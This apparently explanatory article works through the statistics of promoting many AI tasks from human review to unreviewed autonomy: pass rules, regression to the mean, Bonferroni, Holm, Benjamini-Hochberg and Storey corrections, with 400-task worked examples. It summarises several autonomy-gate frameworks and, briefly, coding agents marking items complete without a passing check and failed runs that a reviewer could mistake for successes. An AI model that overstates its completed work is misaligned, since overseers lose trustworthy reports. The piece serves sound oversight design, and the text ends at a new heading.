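# Multiplicity and regression to the mean when many AI tasks are promoted at once

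## How AI tasks are promoted from human review to working alone

Organisations increasingly decide task by task whether an AI system may work without a person checking its work first. Two statistical effects complicate these decisions when there are many tasks. *Multiplicity* means that the more tests an organisation runs, the more passes occur by chance. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. An organisation that tests several hundred tasks and promotes the ones that pass will therefore promote some that passed only by luck. The AI will then do worse on those tasks, although neither it nor the work has changed.

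A *task* here is a recurring kind of work for which someone makes a single decision about autonomy. In Utah's test of AI prescription renewals, for instance, renewing one class of prescription is a task. A *run* is the AI's attempt at one instance of the task, and a reviewer judges it a success or a failure. *Promotion* is the decision to let the AI do the task without a person reviewing each run beforehand. It is based on a *promotion test*, a set of reviewed runs with a pass rule such as "at least 48 of 50 runs succeeded". An organisation's *portfolio* is all the tasks it tests for promotion.

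Schemes of this kind are already in use. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes AI agents that diagnose and repair network faults at a large cloud provider. The agents can have one of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent suggests actions for an engineer to carry out, and at the highest it can also refine its own procedures. To move up a level, an agent must meet set thresholds for a minimum period on five measures, including its success rate and how often people override it. If it fails too often in one category of incident, it drops to a lower level for that category but keeps its level in the others. Malik does not report the thresholds or the minimum period, so readers cannot calculate how often the rule would promote the wrong category.

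### The Digital Apprentice rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a more explicit rule. In its framework, an AI system learns a professional's way of working and earns autonomy one skill at a time. Each skill corresponds to a task and sits in one of four tiers. In Pre-L0, the AI only observes. In L0, the sandbox, it writes isolated drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In L1, its outputs are intended for real use, but a person must approve each one before it has any outside effect. In L2, the AI carries out the skill by itself under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. Only the step from L1 to L2 is a promotion in the sense used here, because a person reviews every output until then.

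Leaving the observation tier takes nothing more than a human authorisation after a set number of sessions. The later steps involve some arithmetic. The system cuts the stream of outputs for one skill into consecutive windows of N outputs that do not overlap, and computes a correction rate for each window W:

ρ(W) = (outputs in W that a person had to correct) ÷ N

If N is 20 and the reviewer corrected three outputs, the rate is 15%. A skill moves up a tier when it meets these conditions:

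- The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier. (Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three to leave room for normal variation.)
- The current rate is also at or below a fixed ceiling.
- Where the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a required proportion of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score. Without a scorer, this condition falls away.
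- A person has explicitly authorised the move. The AI cannot promote itself.

The system demotes a skill automatically, without such authorisation, when the correction rate exceeds a demotion threshold or when the incoming work looks too different from what the AI has seen before. The threshold applies to a rate rather than a single error so that ordinary noise does not keep moving a skill between tiers. To be promoted again, a demoted skill has to meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

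Weber and Taneja do not give values for the window size, the ceiling or the demotion threshold. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a language model as judge, measured output quality and did not test the promotion rule. Suppose a window holds 20 outputs and the ceiling is 5%, which allows one correction. Suppose also that the AI gets 10% of runs wrong, twice the permitted rate, and never improves, and that the reviewer corrects every error. If the runs are independent, the task's correction rate will be at or below the ceiling in 39% of windows. In 27% of comparisons, it will also be lower than it was three windows earlier. The task can therefore satisfy both numerical conditions by chance, and each new window gives it another opportunity to do so.

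The improvement condition is a weaker test than it seems. If a task never changes, its two windows are draws from the same distribution, so the later correction rate is equally likely to be lower or higher than the earlier one, and sometimes the two are tied. Even a task with no corrections in either window fails, because zero is not lower than zero. Much therefore depends on the person who authorises the move and on the reviewers, since a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

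### Other rules and the 95% figure

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, L0 to L4, each with an evidence gate. An organisation would grant a level for one class of task at a time, and an agent would lose it automatically if a metric slipped past its threshold. For L3, where agents run sessions that build on one another and people only audit samples, Khan and Kumar want "claim precision" of at least 95%. This is the share of items an agent marked as complete for which an independent check ran after the last edit. It was 42.2% (136 of 322 items) in their pilot of 45 real coding sessions.

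That is far short of the 95% target, though all the sessions came from one developer. The prototype also recorded only that a check had run, not whether the code passed it, so an agent could reach the target with a good deal of broken work.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes an open protocol for recording work that people and AI agents share. It defines three modes. In shadow mode, the system records an agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, the system can deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's own policy determines what people review. The same checklist applies to the move from shadow to trial and from trial to production: a minimum number of completed tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, caps on how often reviewers override or reject the output, a rate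 of abstention within the expected band, and human sign-off. The paper leaves the values of the caps to each domain. The procedure it sketches also pools the evidence for a whole version of an agent, so a strong record on common, easy tasks could let the agent move into production on a task it does poorly.

A simulation gate tests an agent on invented cases before deployment. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), software generates test scenarios from a formal description of an industry and its regulations, and a language model judges whether the agent handled each one properly. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios may go into production. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs approval from an authorised person, and the gate blocks any agent below 80%. Tuan and Sanyal call these thresholds illustrative and have not yet calibrated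 them against real incident rates. No agent in their pilot reached 95%.

The same figure appears in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which supports promoting a type of action once people approve roughly 95% of the agent's proposals without changes. The guide takes this threshold from one practitioner's article and describes it in its notes on evidence as "stated, not measured", so the figure seems to be more a convention than a finding.

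None of these promotion criteria adjusts for the number of tasks under test, so an organisation would apply the same standard to its only task as to each of 500. Tuan and Sanyal did use a stricter standard of proof in their research results when they compared their way of generating scenarios with three alternatives, because they were making several comparisons at once, but they did not adjust their promotion gate in the same way.

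### Observed pass rate and reliability

Most of these rules do not distinguish a task's reliability from its observed pass rate, but what a test can establish about even one task depends on the difference. A task's *reliability* is the true long-run share of its runs that succeed, which cannot be observed directly. A test gives an *observed pass rate*, which estimates reliability from a limited number of runs and can differ from it considerably. The *required reliability* is the lowest level at which promotion is acceptable, such as 95%. A task is *fit* if its reliability is above the required level and *unfit* otherwise.

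Reliability is specific to an AI system and the mix of work it does, so it may change with a new model or a different kind of case. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed certain market conditions. A severe disruption can remove the justification for letting the agent work alone, even if its model, strategy and tools stay the same.

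Even with everything held constant, a pass can be weak evidence that a task is fit. To measure the strength of that evidence, statisticians start with a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn. For a promotion test, the natural null hypothesis is that the task is unfit. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Unfit tasks can have any reliability up to 95%, so the calculation uses exactly 95%, where an unfit task is most likely to do well. A small p-value means that an unfit task would rarely do so well.

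If 48 of 50 test runs succeed, the observed pass rate is 96%, which clears a 95% bar. But a task with a reliability of exactly 95%, which is just unfit, would do at least this well in 54% of such tests, so the p-value is 0.54. A clearly unfit task, with a reliability of 90%, would do so in 11% of them. Tests of this size are not unusual. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* recommends, as a minimum before deployment, a pass threshold for each metric and a test set of at least 30 to 50 items.

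A p-value is the probability that an unfit task would perform at least as well as the task being tested did. A p-value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that the task has a 5% chance of being unfit. The chance that a task that passed is unfit also depends on how many tasks in the portfolio were unfit to begin with. If all of them were, every promotion would be a mistake, however small the p-values.

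### Two ways to be wrong

A promotion test can produce two kinds of error. A *false promotion* lets an unfit task work alone, so bad work goes out unchecked. A *missed promotion* keeps a fit task under human review, which wastes reviewers' time. An organisation may reasonably tolerate more of one error than the other. The usual way to control false promotions is to promote a task only when its p-value is at or below a fixed level, commonly 0.05. At 0.05, an unfit task has at most a 5% chance of passing a single test.

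*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), a later paper by the researchers who proposed the Digital Apprentice rule, examines the common practice of trusting an agent that acts on a user's computer after ten clean approvals in a row. A task that fails 5% of the time will produce ten clean runs with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so the p-value is 0.60 and the runs give almost no evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Taneja and Weber calculate that, at 95% confidence, ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ten runs are too few to tell an agent with that failure rate from one that never fails, but this does not predict that a quarter of future runs will fail.

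The number of clean runs needed is the smallest N for which 0.95ᴺ is no more than 0.05, which is 59. But as Taneja and Weber point out, those runs are evidence only about the failure rate under review, and promotion removes the reviewer.

The stricter rule also misses more tasks that are fit to promote. A task with 99% reliability is comfortably fit, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs and being missed. At 98% reliability, that chance is 70%. Allowing one failure in 93 runs keeps the chance of a false promotion at 5% or less and cuts the chance of missing a task with 99% reliability to 24%, but it requires 34 more reviewed runs for each task tested. Statisticians call the probability that a test passes a fit task its *power*. With the false-promotion limit held fixed, more power generally requires more runs.

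All of this protects one task at a time. Taneja and Weber write of their own rule, "There is no multiplicity correction." By their calculation, an operator who applies it to 100 lanes (a lane is one class of action on one resource) should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. These figures assume that every lane fails at exactly the tolerated rate. Lanes that fail more often are less likely to pass, and promoting a lane that fails less often is not an error, so a single round of tests on a real portfolio would usually produce fewer than five wrong promotions. The operator can divide the 5% error allowance among the lanes, which makes each test much stricter, or accept a guarantee that holds only for each lane separately.

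## Why some tasks pass by luck and then do worse

Unlike Taneja and Weber's 100 identical lanes, a real portfolio contains some tasks the AI does well and others it does badly.

### An example with 400 tasks

Suppose an organisation tests an AI on 400 tasks and requires 95% reliability on each. The AI is 99% reliable on 100 of the tasks, which are fit, and 90% reliable on the other 300, which are unfit. Nobody at the organisation knows which are which. Each task gets 50 reviewed runs and passes if at most one run fails. The runs are independent and the reviewers make no mistakes.

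A task with reliability r passes if it has no failures or exactly one, so its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = r⁵⁰ + 50 × (1 − r) × r⁴⁹

For a fit task this comes to 0.605 + 0.306 = 0.911, and for an unfit task to 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.034. The organisation should therefore expect to promote, on average, about 91 fit tasks and 10 unfit ones, so about one promotion in ten is false. In most rounds the number of false promotions would be between 4 and 16.

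The promoted tasks failed about 39 of their 5,060 test runs, a rate of 0.77%. If each task does another 50 runs after promotion, the organisation should expect about 96 failures, a rate of 1.90%, which is more than double the test rate even though the AI and the work are the same.

The fit tasks that passed were slightly lucky. They failed 0.67% of their test runs, and their return to their true rate of 1% accounts for part of the rise. The unfit tasks that passed were much luckier, failing 1.7% of their test runs when they will fail 10% of later ones. There are only about ten of these unfit tasks, but they account for roughly three quarters of the rise.

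Sorting all 400 tasks by test result shows where luck affected the results. The task counts are averages over many repetitions of the test, so they are not whole numbers.

| Failures in 50 test runs | Fit tasks | Unfit tasks | Failure rate in the test | Expected failure rate later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 30.6 | 8.6 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 23.4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 41.6 | 6% | 9.7% |
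| 4 or more | 0.2 | 224.9 | 11.7% | 10.0% |

Most of the falsely promoted tasks had failed once. If the organisation required a perfect score, it would falsely promote only one or two tasks, but it would also miss about 31 additional fit tasks.

The failure rate for the tasks with the worst scores falls instead, from 11.7% to 10.0%. If the organisation rewrote the AI's instructions for those tasks and tested them again, it would probably see an improvement even if the new instructions made no difference. Across the whole portfolio, the expected failure rate is 7.75% in both tests.

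### How the starting mix changes the result

Now suppose that only 40 of the 400 tasks are fit and the test is the same. About 36 fit tasks and 12 unfit ones pass, so a quarter of the promoted tasks are unfit. The promoted tasks failed 0.93% of their test runs and will fail 3.3% of later ones.

Each unfit task still has a 3.4% chance of passing, but the number of fit tasks that pass has changed. A fit task is about 27 times as likely to pass as an unfit one (0.911 ÷ 0.034), so a pass multiplies the odds that a task is fit by about 27. This raises the odds from 1:3 to 9:1 in the first portfolio, but only from 1:9 to 3:1 in the second. If none of the 400 tasks were fit, 13 or 14 would still pass.

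An organisation that starts with its most promising tasks should therefore expect a larger share of its promotions to be false when it moves on to harder tasks, even if it keeps the same pass rule. It will rarely know what share of the candidate tasks are truly ready, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false promotions without that information.

The share of promotions that are false also depends on how far the unfit tasks fall short of the requirement. If the 300 unfit tasks in the first portfolio were each just under 95% reliable, each would have about a 28% chance of passing. About 84 would pass, and nearly half of all promotions would be false. Yet the promoted tasks would later fail only 2.9% of their runs, because the wrongly promoted ones only just miss the requirement. The number of false promotions is therefore a poor guide to how much bad work will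 result.

### Real differences and sampling noise

Real portfolios do not divide neatly into tasks at 99% and tasks at 90%, but the same effect occurs whatever the mix. Observed pass rates vary partly because tasks differ in reliability and partly because each task has a limited number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of variation for AI agents. If every task gets N independent runs, then across tasks:

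variance of observed pass rates = variance of reliability + average of r(1 − r) ÷ N

The first term on the right is the real difference between tasks, and the second is sampling noise. Running each task more times reduces the noise but does not change the real differences.

In the first 400-task portfolio, reliability has a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Their variances add, so the observed pass rates have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Real differences in reliability make up 52% of the observed variance.

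That ratio sets how much regression to expect. It equals the correlation between the scores from two identical rounds of testing. When the relationship between the two rounds is a straight line, the expected score in the second round is:

portfolio average + ratio × (first score − portfolio average)

There is no regression when the ratio is 1, but when it is 0 the tasks do not really differ and every score should move all the way back to the average. *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* gives the same rule for medical measurements, where a weaker correlation means a larger regression. In the 400-task example, the ratio would be only 0.30 with 20 runs per task and 0.81 with 200.

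The straight line is an approximation, and a rough one in this example. It predicts a later failure rate of 3.7% for a task with a perfect score, but the true rate is 1.2% because almost every perfect score comes from a fit task. The ratio describes regression across the whole portfolio, but how far the top scorers regress also depends on how reliability is distributed across tasks. Shrinkage methods use such information to adjust each task's estimate.

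Promotion also makes the effect easier to notice. The medical review *Regression to the mean* found that regression is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a subgroup selected by its first score. An organisation that monitors only its promoted tasks is following up such a subgroup. It sees good scores get worse but has no later scores for the rejected tasks, many of which would have improved.

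### Galton, Secrist and Hotelling

The English scientist Francis Galton described regression to the mean in 1886 in *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, a study of the heights of 930 adult children and their parents. He compared each child with the "mid-parent", an average of the two parents' heights. Tall parents tended to have children shorter than themselves, and short parents tended to have children taller than themselves. According to his diagram *Rate of Regression in Hereditary Stature*, the children were on average about two thirds as far from the population average as their mid-parents.

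Regression to the mean in height also appears backwards in time, so it doesn't require a force that pulls families towards the average. The economist Milton Friedman notes in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992) that the fathers of tall sons tended to be shorter than their sons. Similarly, if the organisation retested all 400 tasks and picked those with the best second-round scores, those tasks would on average have scored lower in the first round, so they would seem to have improved. The analogy with height is limited, because Galton's children really did differ in height from their parents, whereas a promoted task's reliability stays the same and only its score changes.

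Horace Secrist, an economist at Northwestern University, mistook this pattern for a law of business. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), he followed department stores and firms in dozens of other trades over about a decade. He grouped the firms by their first-year results and plotted each group's average over time. The best groups declined and the worst improved, and Secrist concluded that competition was making business mediocre.

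The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book that year. In the passage Friedman quotes, Hotelling pointed out that the lines would have spread apart if Secrist had instead grouped the firms by their results in the final year. To show real convergence, Secrist would have needed to find that the variance among individual firms was shrinking.

Secrist objected that this was not what he had meant to prove. Hotelling (1934) replied that in that case the book's thesis was trivial, because simple mathematics guarantees the result. He compared proving it with business data to "proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns". Suppose individual results have the same spread each year, the groups are narrow, and one year's results are linearly related to the next year's with correlation r. The variance among the group averages will then fall to r² times its original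 value.

The theorem also covers curved relationships, where the ratio is different but still below 1. If the organisation grouped its 400 tasks by their first test scores and tested them all again, the variance among the group averages would fall to about 41% of its original value. A chart of those groups would look much like Secrist's, although the individual scores would be as spread out as in the first test.

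Friedman found economists making the same mistake nearly sixty years later. A review of a book on productivity used a chart of 16 countries to argue that those furthest behind in 1950 had grown fastest. When Friedman plotted growth against 1979 productivity instead of 1950 productivity, the pattern largely disappeared except for Japan and the United States. But the variation among the countries had fallen, so they really had converged. Regression to the mean can occur alongside a real change, which complicates the use of alarms after promotion.

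Hotelling's test assumes that measurement error is equal in the years compared, a point Friedman credits to the economist Moses Abramovitz. That assumption can easily fail for promoted tasks. If the organisation increased the number of runs per task from 50 to 200, the variance of its 400 tasks' pass rates would fall by 36% even if their reliability stayed the same.

### How much real agents vary

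How much results regress depends on how much an agent's results vary between tasks and between runs of the same task. Li, Ko and colleagues measured both in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) using Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records with software tools. A program then checks whether the agent changed the right records and nothing else. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, resetting the records each time.

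A Thinkingbox task is a single fixed case, such as one employee's request for access to one application. A task that an organisation would promote covers many such cases. Runs of the same case differ only because the agent makes random choices and the simulated user words its replies differently.

| Model | Average pass rate | Cases passed in all 20 runs | Cases passed in no run | Cases with mixed results |
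|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

A model's average pass rate is a poor guide to how many tasks will pass by luck. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra gave the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the cases, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. A short test would therefore give a much clearer picture of which cases GPT-6 Astra can do than of which cases Kimi-K3 can do.

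Li and colleagues report standard errors, which can be used to estimate how much of the variance in each model's results comes from real differences between cases. For a single run, that share is about 80% for Claude Opus 5 and about 45% for Kimi-K3. With 20 runs per case, it is above 90% for both models, so repeating the whole benchmark would show little regression to the mean.

That result probably does not carry over to promotion tests. Thinkingbox includes cases that a model always fails and others that it always passes, so the real differences between cases are very large. An organisation would mostly test tasks that already seem to go well. When their reliabilities lie between 90% and 99%, as in the 400-task example, measured pass rates vary almost as much from noise as from real differences between tasks, even with 50 runs per task.

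A perfect score on 20 runs is weak evidence too. A case that passes 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for such a score, although the true reliability may be lower than 100%.

Their framework also shows why a promotion test should cover many different cases. It distinguishes a scenario, the instances within it, and repeated attempts at each instance, which correspond to a task, its cases, and repeated runs of each case in a promotion test. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 instances, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.48. Its standard error was 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping of attempts by instance, but only 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent.

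Repeating the same 20 cases indefinitely would still leave a standard error of about 0.07, because repeats give no information about other cases. The simulation exaggerates the problem for most promotion tests, since real cases of one task are unlikely to range evenly from certain failure to certain success. If all the cases were equally hard, the two calculations would agree on average. The noise formula used for the 400 tasks works when each run uses a new case drawn at random from the task's normal work.

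The example also assumed that reviewers catch every failure. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had finished normally after taking an action meant to change a record. A reviewer who read only the final reply could have passed many of these runs. If the organisation later checked the records, promoted tasks would seem to get worse because the measurement had changed, which is a separate problem from regression to the mean.

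Milletarì and Kundu also compared the Qwen3.8-27B model before and after further training on similar work. The average pass rate rose in all five areas of business, but the pass rate changed on 417 of the 507 cases and fell on 126 of those. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 164 of the changes. Some of those 164 may also be noise, because the interval should exclude zero by chance for about one in twenty unchanged cases, and they did not adjust for making 507 comparisons.

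## Limiting the share of wrong promotions in one round of tests

An organisation that tests many tasks at once can limit its false promotions in two main ways. It can limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of making even one false promotion. Or it can limit the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of promotions that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no promotions. Limiting the FDR gives a weaker guarantee but usually lets many more fit tasks through. The tasks covered by one limit form a *family*.

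### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With m tasks and a family-wise limit of α, the organisation promotes a task only if its p-value is at most α/m. Each unfit task then has at most an α/m chance of passing. There are at most m unfit tasks, so the chance that any of them passes is at most α, whether or not the tests are independent. Taneja and Weber's operator would apply this correction by splitting a 5% allowance equally among 100 lanes.

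Holm's method starts with Bonferroni's cut-off and relaxes it as tasks pass. The organisation sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is too large and promotes the tasks before it. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves that this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. Suppose m₀ of the tasks are unfit. With probability at least 1 − α, all of their p-values are above α/m₀. In that case no unfit task can be promoted, because the cut-off stays at or below α/m₀ while all m₀ are still waiting. Holm's method promotes every task that Bonferroni would and sometimes a few more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

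Both methods need a lot of evidence. For 400 tasks and a limit of 10%, the first cut-off is 0.00025. Even a task that never fails needs 162 runs to meet it, compared with 59 for a single test at the 5% level.

The methods are strict mainly because they limit the chance of even a single error. Bonferroni's allowance for dependence between tests adds little to this strictness, because if the 400 tests were independent, the true family-wise error rate at that cut-off would still be as high as 9.5%. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that independent events that are each very rare hardly ever happen together, so adding up their probabilities only slightly overstates the chance that at least one happens.

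### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often more protection than people need. In one of their examples, researchers compare two treatments in many subgroups of patients and make a separate recommendation for each subgroup. The researchers may accept a known proportion of wrong recommendations to get more right ones. Promoting tasks is similar because each task gets its own decision and one mistake does not invalidate the others.

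Their procedure has three steps for m tasks and a chosen FDR limit q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Promote the first k tasks. If no rank qualifies, promote nothing.

The procedure finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and rejects that null hypothesis along with all those with smaller p-values, whereas Holm's method stops at the first p-value that is too large. Hemerik sets an exercise with five p-values, 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720, and a limit of 5%. The cut-offs, in order, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first two p-values miss their cut-offs, but the third meets its cut-off exactly, so the procedure rejects all three null hypotheses.

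If an organisation tests m tasks and promotes every one with a p-value of at most t, it should expect no more than mt false promotions, because each unfit task has at most a probability t of being promoted. If it would promote R tasks in total, mt/R is a cautious estimate of the share of promotions that are false. The procedure sets the cut-off at the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q.

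That doesn't yet prove anything, because the organisation chooses t after seeing the results. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short argument that closes the gap when the p-values are independent. Take one unfit task, set its p-value to zero and run the procedure. Call the number of promotions r. The other tasks alone determine r, so it says nothing about this task's real p-value. Now put the real p-value back. The procedure promotes the task only if that p-value is at most qr/m, and in that case the total number of promotions is again r. So the task gets in with probability at most qr/m, and when it does, it adds 1/r to the false share. On average it adds at most

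(qr/m) × (1/r) = q/m

The r cancels, so the bound doesn't depend on how many tasks pass. Summing over the m₀ unfit tasks gives an FDR of at most q × m₀/m, which is never more than q.

The guarantee also holds for promotion tests if the p-values are valid and the tests are independent. It can fail when the tests are dependent, and *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) reports that it does for certain correlated two-sided tests.

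### An example with 200 runs per task

With only 50 runs per task, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 10% would promote nothing in the earlier 400-task example. A perfect score on 50 runs has a p-value of 0.077, so the procedure would promote the tasks with perfect scores only if there were at least 308 of them, and there were only about 62.

Suppose instead that each task gets 200 runs. As before, 100 tasks are 99% reliable, but the other 300 are now exactly 95% reliable. For each number of failures, the table gives the expected number of tasks with that many or fewer. The last column is the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off at q = 10%, which is 0.00025 times the number of tasks in that row.

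| Failures, at most | p-value | Fit tasks | Unfit tasks | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | 13.4 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.0023 | 67.7 | 0.7 | 0.0171 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 85.8 | 2.7 | 0.0221 |
| 4 | 0.0264 | 94.8 | 7.9 | 0.0257 |
| 5 | 0.0623 | 98.4 | 18.7 | 0.0293 |

An uncorrected 5% test allows four failures and promotes about 95 fit tasks and 8 unfit ones. Benjamini-Hochberg allows only three failures, because the p-value for four (0.0264) is just over its cut-off, and it promotes about 86 fit tasks and 3 unfit ones. Bonferroni with a 10% limit accepts only perfect scores, so it promotes about 13 fit tasks and almost never an unfit one. Holm's method does no better here, because 13 promotions barely change the cut-off.

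These counts are averages, and individual rounds vary. In roughly one round in five, enough tasks have four or fewer failures for Benjamini-Hochberg to promote all of those tasks. Even so, its FDR over many rounds is only about 4%, well below the 7.5% the formula allows. Failures come in whole numbers, so the p-values jump from 0.0090 to 0.0264 and the procedure usually has to stop short of its limit. The effect is even larger for Bonferroni, whose actual chance of a false promotion is about 1%, although the organisation was willing to accept 10%.

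In this table, just under 8% of the uncorrected test's promotions are false, which is within the 10% limit. But that rate depends on a quarter of the tasks being fit. If only 20 of the 400 were fit, the same test would promote about 19 fit tasks and 10 unfit ones, so about a third of its promotions would be false. Benjamini-Hochberg would tighten the cutoff to two failures and promote about 14 fit tasks and 1 unfit one. If no tasks were fit, the uncorrected test would promote about 11, while Benjamini-Hochberg would promote none in about 98% of rounds.

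### Storey's method

Benjamini-Hochberg behaves as if every task might be unfit, which is why its FDR is at most q × m₀/m and not q. The statistician John Storey proposed estimating the unfit share and using up the slack. Fit tasks rarely have large p-values. The p-values of tasks exactly at the required level are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate of the number of unfit tasks. For a general threshold λ, the estimate is:

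estimated unfit share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) ÷ (m × (1 − λ))

The organisation then runs Benjamini-Hochberg with q divided by this share. In the 200-run example, about 164 tasks fail at least ten times, which puts their p-values above 0.5. The estimate is 165/200, or 82%, and the new limit is 10% ÷ 0.82, or 12.2%. This limit admits tasks with four failures, so Storey's method promotes about 95 fit tasks and 8 unfit ones. That is nine more fit tasks and five more unfit ones than Benjamini-Hochberg alone promotes, and the organisation stays within its 10% limit.

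The true unfit share is 75%, so the estimate is somewhat high. The cause is again that failure counts are whole numbers, which puts 54.5% of the p-values for tasks at exactly 95% above 0.5, rather than half. *Multiple testing with discrete data* (2014) finds that Storey's estimate can be too cautious for this kind of data, and *Modified estimator for the proportion of true null hypotheses under discrete setup* (2020) attributes the excess to an additional upward bias, which also affects tests based on counts of successes.

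A bigger problem for task promotion is that most unfit tasks will be well below the requirement. If the 300 unfit tasks were 90% reliable, nearly all of them would fail at least ten times, and the estimated unfit share would be 150%. An organisation would have to cap the estimate at 100%, which would give the same result as plain Benjamini-Hochberg. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values*. The FDR limit still holds, but both methods miss fit tasks that they could safely have accepted.

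One remedy Seo and colleagues describe is to ignore very large p-values and count only those in a middle band. In the 90% portfolio, an organisation could count only the tasks with eight or nine failures. There would be about one such task, which suggests that hardly any unfit tasks are close to the bar. The estimated share would fall to about 2%, and the method would then accept up to nine failures, promoting nearly all 100 fit tasks and about one unfit task. This very good result relies on a count of about one.

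Seo and colleagues propose also estimating how far below the bar the unfit cases lie and recomputing every p-value accordingly. They compared the methods on 5,746 protein sites from ovarian tumours, looking for sites that were more active in one subtype of the cancer than in another. Storey's method found 260, the middle-band method 326 and their own 400. Nobody knows how many of the additional findings are correct. All the methods kept to the FDR limit in their simulations, but the simulated scores were normally distributed, and the new method assumes that every result below some chosen point comes from an unfit case. An organisation with a few hundred tasks and whole-number failure counts would want to test the method on a simulation of its own portfolio before relying on it.

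### What an FDR limit does not promise

The FDR is an average over many imagined repetitions of the whole round, but an organisation runs the round only once. In the 200-run example, the average share of false promotions under Benjamini-Hochberg is about 4%, but the share would exceed 10% in about one round in eight. In general, a 10% FDR limit still allows up to a 20% chance that half or more of the promotions are false. If none of the tasks are fit, every promotion is false, and the limit only makes promotions rare.

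Hemerik describes the stricter goal of keeping the false share below a chosen level with high probability. One method, by Lehmann and Romano, works down the sorted p-values as Holm's does but with looser cut-offs. In the 200-run example, if the organisation wants to be 90% sure that at most 10% of its promotions are false, the method would usually allow one failure and promote about 41 tasks. That is fewer than half as many as Benjamini-Hochberg would promote.

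An FDR limit also doesn't give the probability that a particular task on the list is unfit. Of the tasks that Storey's method promotes in the example, fewer than 8% are unfit. But among those with exactly four failures, about nine are fit and five are unfit, so more than a third are false promotions. Almost none of those with perfect scores are unfit. Finding the probability for a single task requires a different calculation, which uses the results of the whole portfolio.

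The 10% limit also does not apply to subsets of the promoted tasks. For example, if the organisation promotes 89 tasks and launches the 15 with the most traffic first, the limit does not cover those 15 on their own.

Adding easy tasks can also loosen the test for hard ones. Barber and Samworth (2025), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, quote Finner and Roters, who called this "cheating with FDR". An experimenter who wants to reject one hypothesis can add a second that is almost certain to be rejected, and then test the first at twice the nominal level. Suppose the organisation expands the example's 400 tasks to 500 by adding 100 that the AI never fails. The cut-off loosens from three failures to four, and the number of unfit tasks promoted rises from about 3 to 8. Only about 4% of all promotions are wrong, because there are now 100 more correct ones, but the eight unfit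 tasks are no safer than before.

If the organisation instead added 800 hopeless tasks, the cut-off would tighten to two failures and the number of fit tasks promoted would fall from about 86 to 68.

### Choosing the family

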